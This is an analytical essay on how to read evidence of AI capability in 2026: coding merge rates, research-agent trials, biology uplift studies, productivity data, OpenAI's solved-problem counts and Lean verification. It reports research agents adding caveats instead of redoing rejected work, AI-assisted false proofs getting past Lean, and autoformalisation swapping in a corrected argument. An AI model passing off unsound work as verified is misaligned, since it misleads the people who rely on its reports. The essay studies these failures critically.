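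METR's study measures how often a model's first draft is ready to use. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise the change and resubmit it, so METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* therefore overstates the result by reporting that about half of the passing solutions would never get merged.

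The size of the gap also depends on METR's assumptions. If maintainers accepted some of the old human changes more readily because they recognised them, the adjustment is too small and the models look worse than they should. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. Its check on 27 problems found only one exception, although OpenAI has found that tests written for one particular repair can wrongly fail others. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may well be different for current models. METR has even weaker evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than the score. Across all five models, the score rose faster by 9.6 percentage points a year, but among those that were the best at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points and not statistically significant.

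Open-ended research has no automated tests, so people have to judge its quality. Conference reviewers can do this, but their decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The graders had spent months on the same question, and the agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished.

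For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven research team members who answered a survey question on this had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The judges still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

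One agent was supposed to design a way to detect changes in a model's data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no internal signal would. The judge called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that their papers were too weak, but the agents added caveats instead of starting over. Both left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. The team saw many of the same failures when it repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

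Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. The judges knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases could have affected how harsh the grades were, but they hardly explain why an agent with days left and money to spend kept polishing a paper that its own reviewers had rejected. The agents would probably have done well on a benchmark of research engineering, but a high score would have been weak evidence that a researcher would want the paper.

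### Trials with and without the tool

Both studies judged work that AI had done almost alone. Most people use AI as an aid, and it can be a good one even if its first drafts need work. A randomised trial directly tests whether a tool helps people by randomly assigning them to work with or without it. Any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is then due to the tool.

In 2025, METR published a trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer when they used the AI tools of early that year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the slowdown as 19%. The result surprised METR, because the best models then could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems unaided. The later finding about maintainers makes it a little less surprising, since code that passes the tests but isn't fit to merge leaves someone with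 more work. Other controlled experiments found that developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, but such tasks are much more like benchmark questions than like maintaining a large, familiar program. The tools METR tested are now far out of date, but the trial remains a clear case of AI tools slowing work despite respectable benchmark scores.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial outside programming, which tested whether language models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone could misuse. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of tasks that modelled the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet only.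 The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. Because so few people finished, this is not good evidence that the models were useless. The true success rate with language models could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without the models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

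Partial progress was more informative. The group with language models did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In cell culture, the task with the most successes, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely helped modestly.

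The results are very different for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with the models was about three and a half times as high as without them. The two studies used different tasks, so their numbers are only roughly comparable.

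Hong and colleagues suggest reasons for the difference. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences for one of the tasks. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, people who had the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

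A trial like this takes so long that newer models usually exist by the time the results appear. It also measures the tool only as particular people use it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill with them will improve.

### Following the output downstream

Records from ordinary work cover far more people over a longer period than experiments do, but nobody assigns the tools at random. People who adopt them may be more eager or busier than those who don't, so researchers have to estimate what the adopters would have done without the tools.

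He et al. studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced a target in June 2025. Within a year, engineers were to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The researchers had records for 802 developers. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

Some of this rise would have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and used comparisons with coworkers in the same months to remove company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and then kept growing with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because two other methods gave averages of 14% and 18% over the whole period,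 neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

An announced target gives people a reason to game it, and the easiest way to game this one would be to split work into smaller pull requests. Instead, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. This is evidence against splitting, but only weak evidence of more useful work, because AI tools tend to write longer code. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

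The target also changed what a merged pull request meant. In METR's study, a merge decision was a maintainer's considered judgment. At this company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share merged fell only from 91% to 85%. A merged pull request in 2026 was therefore weaker evidence that a person had examined the code and found it good.

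This did not lead to an obvious collapse in quality. Developers reversed merged changes about as rarely as before, but He and colleagues point out that such signs miss many defects and reveal little about how hard the code will be to maintain. Spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, a more than tenfold increase per pull request. The company had generous budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit rather than an industry average.

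Pull requests are still several steps from finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, through to the release of new versions. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work alone on an assigned task.

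The table covers the work in order, from writing code to releasing a program. A commit is a saved set of related changes. The last column shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted by the model | All tools, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +290% |
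| Commits | +36% | +30% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +30% |

Each measure is a proxy for useful software. The later ones are closer to what users want, and on the whole they rise less. A company could claim a seventeenfold gain if it reported only lines of code, but a gain of 30% if it reported releases. The 180% rise in commits includes work by autonomous agents, but the 30% rise in releases does not, because those agents can't publish a release themselves. Without them, commits rise by about 145%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

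The predictions come from a model in which every stage needs both the output of the stage before it and human effort. More of one can only partly make up for a shortage of the other. With the values that Demirer and colleagues estimated, and with human effort held constant, multiplying one stage's output by x multiplies the next stage's output by

(0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

This never exceeds 1.59, however large x becomes. Over the five steps from code to release, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. They chose its two values to fit the autocomplete results, so the close match in the table is not independent support for it.

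The number of releases is also a weak measure because it doesn't reflect what is in them. If a developer publishes a new version every month and AI allows twice as many improvements in each, the count stays the same. Demirer and colleagues turned to app stores to get closer to users. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Growth was slower in the Chrome store for browser extensions, and Google's Android store recovered mildly after a long decline.

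Total use of new apps did not grow with their number. For each month's new apps, the researchers added up downloads over the next three months, or ratings in Apple's store, where they couldn't see downloads. These totals stayed flat in the Apple and Android stores and kept falling in the Chrome store. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. These figures cover whole stores and have no comparison group, so they can't show which apps developers made with AI or what would have happened without it.

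### Delays, older models and bottlenecks

People who expect more from AI can reply that the benefits take time. Businesses bought computers for years before productivity rose, because they first had to reorganise their work and train people. He et al. see the same pattern in their company, where the doubling came in the tenth month. In the GitHub data, the effect on releases also grows gradually after adoption. A study that stops after a few weeks would miss most of these gains, and even three months may be too short for users to discover a good app.

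One reply is that these studies tested older models and that better ones will close the gap. This applies most clearly to METR's two studies and the biology trial, which all used models from 2025 or earlier. It is weaker against Kirgis and colleagues, who used models from 2026, though they could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

The two downstream studies interpret the gains over time differently. He et al. associate them with developers' growing use of the tools, while Demirer et al. mainly credit better models, because the output of early Claude Code users rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Those users had also had months of practice by then, so the timing is only suggestive. He et al. tried to isolate the effect of new models but failed, because a made-up release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Whether the gains come from growing use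 or better models matters to a firm deciding whether to train its staff or wait for the next model.

Organisations may also limit the gains. If a company's reviewers can check only 100 changes a month, a tool that writes 200 good ones will not double what the company ships, so flat output doesn't show that the code is bad. A manager can judge whether the tool pays for itself today without knowing the cause, but needs to know it to decide what to do next. A better model will not help much if the delay is in review, and more reviewers will not help if the code isn't worth merging.

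Users outside the company have limited time and attention, so good new apps may simply be hard for them to find. Demirer and colleagues accept this, and accept that their data can't distinguish it from low quality. But they rule out the possibility that the new apps suit a few people very well, because so many attract almost nobody. That seems too strong, since an app built for a family or a small club could be very useful to its five users and still count as a failure. The data also omit software that companies write for their own use, where much of the value may lie. Download totals are closer to usefulness than lines of code are, but they are still a proxy.

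## Reading a count of solved mathematical problems

If nobody has solved a problem, a model cannot have memorised the answer, as it might have for an ordinary benchmark. A correct solution is also new knowledge, unlike another pass on SWE-bench. In 2026, AI companies began to report how many open problems their models had solved. Such a count depends on what the company calls a problem, how many problems it tried, how much it spent and who checked the answers. It also depends on whether an answer was already in print and whether the model proved the statement mathematicians cared about.

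### Announced successes and missing failures

Tao warns that most public evidence about AI and mathematics did not come from controlled tests. Companies announce successes and not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing cost. Suppose one company's system solves 10 of the 20 problems it tries, and another company's system solves 10 of 1,000. Both companies can announce ten solved problems, but a mathematician with a new problem would have a much better chance of solving it with the first system.

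In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which was about 80 years old. Erdős thought that, among n points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had once tried to disprove the conjecture, was impressed.

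Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the model's full output, explained that most people who worked on the conjecture had tried to prove it because they shared Erdős's belief that it was true, while the model patiently applied known techniques to disproving it. Marcus relays this explanation from the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. Newport adds that mathematicians had to find the counterexample in a long transcript and rewrite it as a standard proof. The headline is fair about who had the idea, but it omits the mathematicians' work. It also gives no success rate, because OpenAI came across the disproof while evaluating the model and reported the problem it had solved.

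By 1 August, OpenAI had published ten more results, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls "a selection". thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Willison (2026) took this to mean $2,000 per result, ten times as much. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. If the model failed on nine problems for every one it solved, at the same cost each, the total cost per solution would be about $2,000, as Willison stated.

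In September, OpenAI went further and claimed more than 100 solved problems without naming them. Nobody outside the company could check that count.

### The October 2026 release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. This time it also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems.

OpenAI sorted its 722 manuscripts into 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs, so the number of manuscripts is not the number of solved problems. Some families contain only partial progress, so 372 isn't the number of solved problems either, although headlines such as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) present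 it that way.

A strict count of solved famous problems would leave out the best-known result in the release, because the problem it bears on, the Riemann hypothesis, is still open. The hypothesis implies that the zeta function has no zeros whose real part is greater than 1/2. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that one manuscript claims the function has none whose real part is greater than 7/8. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that this would earn a human an instant Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

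The table shows how much the total depends on the unit:

| What one counts | Number | Compared with the 4,000 problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts at release | 722 | 18% |
| Manuscripts after withdrawals | 719 | 18% |
| Families of related results | 372 | 9% |
| Problems with a Lean proof at release | 127 | 3% |
| Problems from a list of the top 500 | 90 | 2% |

The percentages for manuscripts are not success rates, since one problem can produce several manuscripts. The figure of 127 comes from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The last row is a count by a group called Proof of Atlas, repeated in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). That count depends on who drew up the list of 500. The same post quotes someone who asked AI models to rank the mathematical discoveries of the past three years. Results from the new release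 made up 81% of that ranking, but only 59% of the top 100 chosen by one of the models, Claude Fable 5.1.

Even the 9% for families is only a rough guide to how often the model succeeds. It could be too low, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, or too high, because some of the proofs may be wrong. Nobody outside the company knows how it chose the 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suggested the model had posed some of the questions itself, because those questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

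If they are right, the denominator is less informative than it seems, because a system that sets its own questions can drift towards those it can answer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Specialists could then judge whether those problems were harder than the ones it solved.

### Cost and attempts

OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service. That estimate covers only the successes. If the failures took as long, 4,000 problems would have needed 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families. That would still be remarkably little computing for research mathematics, but it is more than ten times OpenAI's figure.

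The three-hour average is an especially poor guide to what the most famous results cost. The work on the zeta function did not follow the standard procedure, and neither did a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI has said it put millions of dollars of computing power into its effort on the Millennium problems, which included Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model and repeat the results. OpenAI did not publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem, although thezvi quotes a line that told the model to solve the problem fully even if it was open. Shortly before, Meta made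 the smaller claim that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians write six papers solving five open problems. Outsiders can try the same thing much more easily with Meta's model, because the mathematicians used the ordinary chat window.

### Who had checked the results

On 7 October, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae writes that experts detected the error.

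Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, which is only a minimum for the error rate because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts properly in a day. The case also shows that the manuscripts are not independent. If several papers use the same construction, one wrong sign can invalidate them all, so five such papers are not five times as much evidence as one.

Lean proofs reduce this uncertainty, but reports differ on how many there are. The 127 problems with Lean code at release make up 34% of the 372. Infobae gives a later figure from the repository, about 42% of the main results. That is roughly 300 results if each manuscript has one main result, or about 156 if each family has one. A company representative said about half were published without full verification. These figures may all be correct, since they seem to use different units and dates. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs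 and record corrections as new versions, so anyone who cites a total from the repository should give the date.

OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that includes Gowers and Martin Hairer, another Fields Medallist. Engadget says, apparently mistakenly, that the group confirmed the results. The group did say that the release contained solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but International Business Times reports that it has not endorsed the findings. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the group has asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that the scientific community cannot use.

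Specialists will also disagree about which results matter. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. One person's reading of 30 manuscripts cannot represent the whole collection. Still, a count gives the same weight to a result that specialists have wanted for decades as to one they would pass over.

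### What "open" means in the Erdős database

Many claims about solved problems refer to Thomas Bloom's online database of more than 1,000 Erdős problems. Much of the work on these problems takes place in the comments on their pages. Quanta Magazine describes how a mathematician named van Doorn left the first comment on Problem 1102 in October 2025. In early November he posted partial progress, made without AI, and someone replied the same day. The site helps people work together, but its labels can be incomplete because they depend on what its maintainers and visitors know.

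In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Rambler's *OpenAI раскритиковали за ложный анонс математического прорыва* reports Bloom's objection that "open" on his site means only that he personally knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The original posts disappeared, and OpenAI representatives admitted the mistake. The model's work was useful, since finding a forgotten paper can save a mathematician months, but it produced no new solutions.

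*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows how much a count can shrink when people check it. In December 2025, the team ran an AI agent on 700 problems that the database listed as open. The agent checked its own work and kept 212 candidate solutions. Experts could clearly grade 200 of them, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 solved the problem as literally worded, which often made it trivial. Eight of the 13 intended problems already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new.

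A careless press release could have claimed 212 solutions or 63, with some basis for either figure. The rate of five out of 700, or 0.7%, is out of date because much stronger models followed within months, but the reasons the count shrank still apply. The 50 misread problems are the most instructive because a proof assistant would have accepted formal versions of those proofs. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, not difficult.

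Any total drawn from the database is also provisional, because the database has a backlog of unchecked AI-generated proofs. The total will probably be too high if it includes all of them and too low if it includes none.

### Lists fixed in advance

The best protection against selective reporting is to choose the problems before anyone knows which ones the model can solve. First Proof, an independent project, does this with batches of ten research problems, contributed by working mathematicians who have solved them but whose solutions have never appeared online. This also avoids the trouble with calling a problem "open", because the contributor knows the answer and a model cannot look it up. When the first batch came out, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and shared its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

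For the second batch, the organisers tested four AI systems under controlled conditions, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026. Experts refereed the solutions for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

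The seven solved problems are the combined successes of four systems, so they don't show that any one AI system can solve 70% of such problems. A combined total is usually higher than the best single score, because different systems solve different problems. Four systems that each solved only 26% of the problems, independently of one another, would together solve about 70%. From the total alone, one can conclude only that the best system solved between two and seven problems. Ten problems is also a small sample. Even if a single system had solved seven of them, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

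Repeated attempts raise a count in the same way. FrontierMath Erdős, which appeared in September 2026, is a fixed set of 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them (3%) on a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 (7%) over all attempts, at a cost of more than $220,000. That is more than $44,000 for each of the five solutions, while OpenAI estimated about $200 for each of its ten selected results. The problems differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but most of the difference could easily come from including failed attempts only in the first.

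Fixed lists of unsolved problems are hard to grade because nobody has an answer key. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with HorizonMath, a public set of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers are hard to find but easy for a program to check. Some require an object with certain properties, or one that beats the best published example. Others require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only calculate approximately, such as an integral equal to about 1.77425. The model is given at most five significant figures, and the program then compares the model's formula with a reference value to as many as 20 digits. A formula that fits the visible digits by luck will almost certainly fail on the rest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a match is not a proof, and they regard such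 formulas as high-confidence conjectures.

Most leading models scored below 10% on HorizonMath. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three solutions that appear to be new. The benchmark includes some problems that people have already solved, which are used for calibration, so a model's score does not measure how many discoveries it made. It also covers only problems whose answer is a definite object or formula, which leaves out most of the theorems mathematicians try to prove.

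Even a fixed list changes over time. Epoch AI started FrontierMath: Open Problems with a small set of unsolved problems and removed some after they were solved. The easier problems are presumably solved first, so a later model that solves 2 of the remaining 10 may be stronger than an earlier one that solved 4 of 14. To compare models over time, an evaluator should keep the original list and record which system solved each problem and when.

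### What the count does show

The claim that AI systems cannot do research mathematics was refuted in 2026. One correct solution to a real research problem is enough to disprove it, even if we don't know how many problems the systems attempted. We do need that number to estimate how likely a system is to solve the next problem. Critics who point to undisclosed failures therefore have a good argument against claims about success rates, but not against the claim that AI systems can do research mathematics.

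The evidence includes more than OpenAI's own claims. In First Proof, outside experts graded solutions that publicly available models produced for unpublished problems. Wang and colleagues list results from Anthropic, including a counterexample by Claude Fable 5 to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Even if only problems with Lean proofs are counted, the October release contained 127, from a model that had been working for only weeks.

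The range of the release is at least as informative as its size. Earlier in the year, Gowers observed that the most celebrated AI results were almost all counterexamples. The October manuscripts include claimed proofs of positive statements, among them the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had known her. If these proofs are correct, it will be much harder to argue that the models succeed only at finding counterexamples.

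Another manuscript concerns how fast a computer can multiply two n × n matrices, which are tables of numbers. The number of steps grows roughly as n to some power. The best known exponent had been about 2.37, and the new claim is 2.25. Once n is large enough, doubling it would then multiply the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. Nobody has yet found a realistic case in which the new method is faster. The result adds at most one to a count of solved problems, even though the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the improvement to Bob Beamon's long jump, which broke the world record by an enormous margin.

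### Whether problems can be used up

The Fields Medallists' declaration warns that mass-producing answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". The argument is that a problem is useful while it is open, and solving it can't be undone. An open problem attracts people who invent methods to solve it, and supervisors choose problems for students partly to develop their skills. Once a company announces an answer, finding another proof earns much less credit. People may then move on, as they did from foliations after Thurston's theorems, and the methods they would have invented may never appear.

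Navier–Stokes is the strongest case for this worry. Hairer told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that everyone had expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians working on it, thought that understanding it deeply would provide new tools for studying fluids. The AI proof is 166 dense pages long, and James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, said it had so far been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. If people were close to solving the problem themselves, the early answer may have deprived them of a proof that would have taught them more.

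The natural reply is that many other problems would have stayed unsolved for a long time, perhaps forever. The unit-distance conjecture stood for 80 years, and most people who worked on it tried to prove it, though it was false. OpenAI claimed that its ten results from the summer were on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Answering a problem nobody is working on takes little away from anyone. An answer can also save effort, because people stop looking in the wrong direction.

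This reply is convincing for neglected problems, but the October release also includes a claimed proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya maximal conjecture. People were making rapid progress in that area, and Hong Wang had received a Fields Medal in July for work on a closely related question. A decade without progress is also weaker evidence than it seems, since hard problems often go unsolved for decades before someone finds an approach that works. No one can know what would have happened with a particular problem without the AI proof, so a count of solved problems can't settle the argument for either side.

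The loss need not be permanent, either. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper doesn't teach much today but could advance the field after serious rewriting. In Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen expects that interpreting what AI systems produce may take many mathematicians working together, and points out that this is true of human proofs too. The loss becomes permanent only if nobody does that work. With hundreds of results arriving on one day, mathematicians will have to choose which to study, and many of the other problems may end up officially solved with nobody able to explain the answer.

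## Judging a result by whether it can be verified

A count of solved problems gives every solution equal weight, so judging the worth of a particular result requires examining the result itself. Three properties are worth looking for. A result is verifiable if someone other than its producer can check that it is correct with the time and resources they have. It is reusable if others can use its parts, such as lemmas, methods or code, for new purposes. It is teachable if people can learn something from it that they can apply.

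Verifiability corresponds to the verification stage in Tao's chain of five stages. Teachability depends mostly on exposition and digestion. Reusability depends mostly on digestion and canonicalisation, though people can sometimes use a theorem that nobody has digested.

Different people have argued for each property, but nobody appears to have published the three as a set. The closest is an October 2026 article in the Indian Express, which mentions in passing whether results can be "verified, understood and used". In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) attack AI-generated proofs under three different headings, specification, regress and utility, the first two of which concern verification.

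### Checking a formal proof

Someone who receives a proof in Lean should compare its formal statement with the original claim, list the axioms it uses, and run it through Lean's kernel and then through independent kernels. If there is also a written proof, they should check whether both use the same argument.

The comparison of statements needs human judgement. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The theorem assumes that natural numbers start at 1, but in Lean they start at 0. Someone who forgets this can "disprove" it in four lines:

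```lean
def HasSolution (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ a b c : Nat, a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n

theorem fermat_is_false : HasSolution 3 :=
  ⟨0, 1, 1, rfl⟩
```

The definition counts n as having a solution if natural numbers a, b and c satisfy the equation. The theorem states that 3 has a solution, and its proof uses a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. The word `rfl` makes Lean calculate both sides and confirm that 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean correctly accepts the proof. The mistake is in the definition, which should also require a, b and c to be greater than 0. Lean doesn't check whether the name `fermat_is_false` matches what was proved, so a reader who trusts the name will be misled.

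Serious attempts also contain mistakes like this. *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean formalisation, with no gaps in the proof, of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later, another forum user quoted a line with a comment marking the zeta function as a stub, or placeholder.

Sometimes nobody yet knows the right definition. DeMillo and Lipton mention Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube with a cubical hole inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F is 4. Euler had not thought of such solids, and mathematicians needed about a century to work out a definition that excludes them. The danger of a wrong definition is greater when an AI system writes its own definitions for an obscure problem than when many experts have read the short statement of a famous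 one.

Axioms are statements accepted without proof, and Lean has three standard ones. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Choice provides an element of any collection known to be non-empty. Quotient soundness allows related objects to be grouped together and treated as equal. Few mathematicians object to these. But an author could add another axiom that asserts the theorem, or use Lean's keyword `sorry`, which marks a gap to fill later. Lean can list what a proof relies on, so both are normally easy to find.

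An assumption can also be one of the theorem's own conditions, in which case the list of axioms will not show it. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) sets out a possible route to a breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations and proves its implications in Lean from the three standard axioms. Its Lean library contains no fluid equations. The theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers, and only their conditions connect them to fluids. Nobody has proved one of those conditions for a real flow. The paper acknowledges this.

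The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks whether each step is valid. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, or kind of object, and a proof as a program that produces an object of that type. The kernel checks that the program has that type. Other software, including an AI system, can help write the proof, and its mistakes do no harm as long as the kernel rejects them.

Kernels can have bugs too, so programmers have written several versions in different languages. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. If two kernels each wrongly accept one bad proof in 1,000, and their faults are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. But if they have the same fault, the second will accept the same bad proofs as the first.

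DeMillo and Lipton report that in the summer of 2026, people using AI tools found ways to get false proofs past the proof checker Lean. One was a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Independent checkers such as nanoda also missed the errors because they shared Lean's weaknesses. DeMillo and Lipton, who have criticised formal verification since the 1970s, conclude that it hides the need for trust without removing it. Some trust does remain, but anyone can rerun a checker, and once programmers fix a bug they can test every old proof again, which is impossible with a referee's judgement.

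None of these checks shows that a formal proof follows the argument in a paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was wrong.

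This happens because autoformalisation usually means that an AI system revises its Lean text until Lean accepts it. That counts as success whether the system has translated the argument, repaired it or replaced it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This worst-case result doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one paper with one Lean file, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

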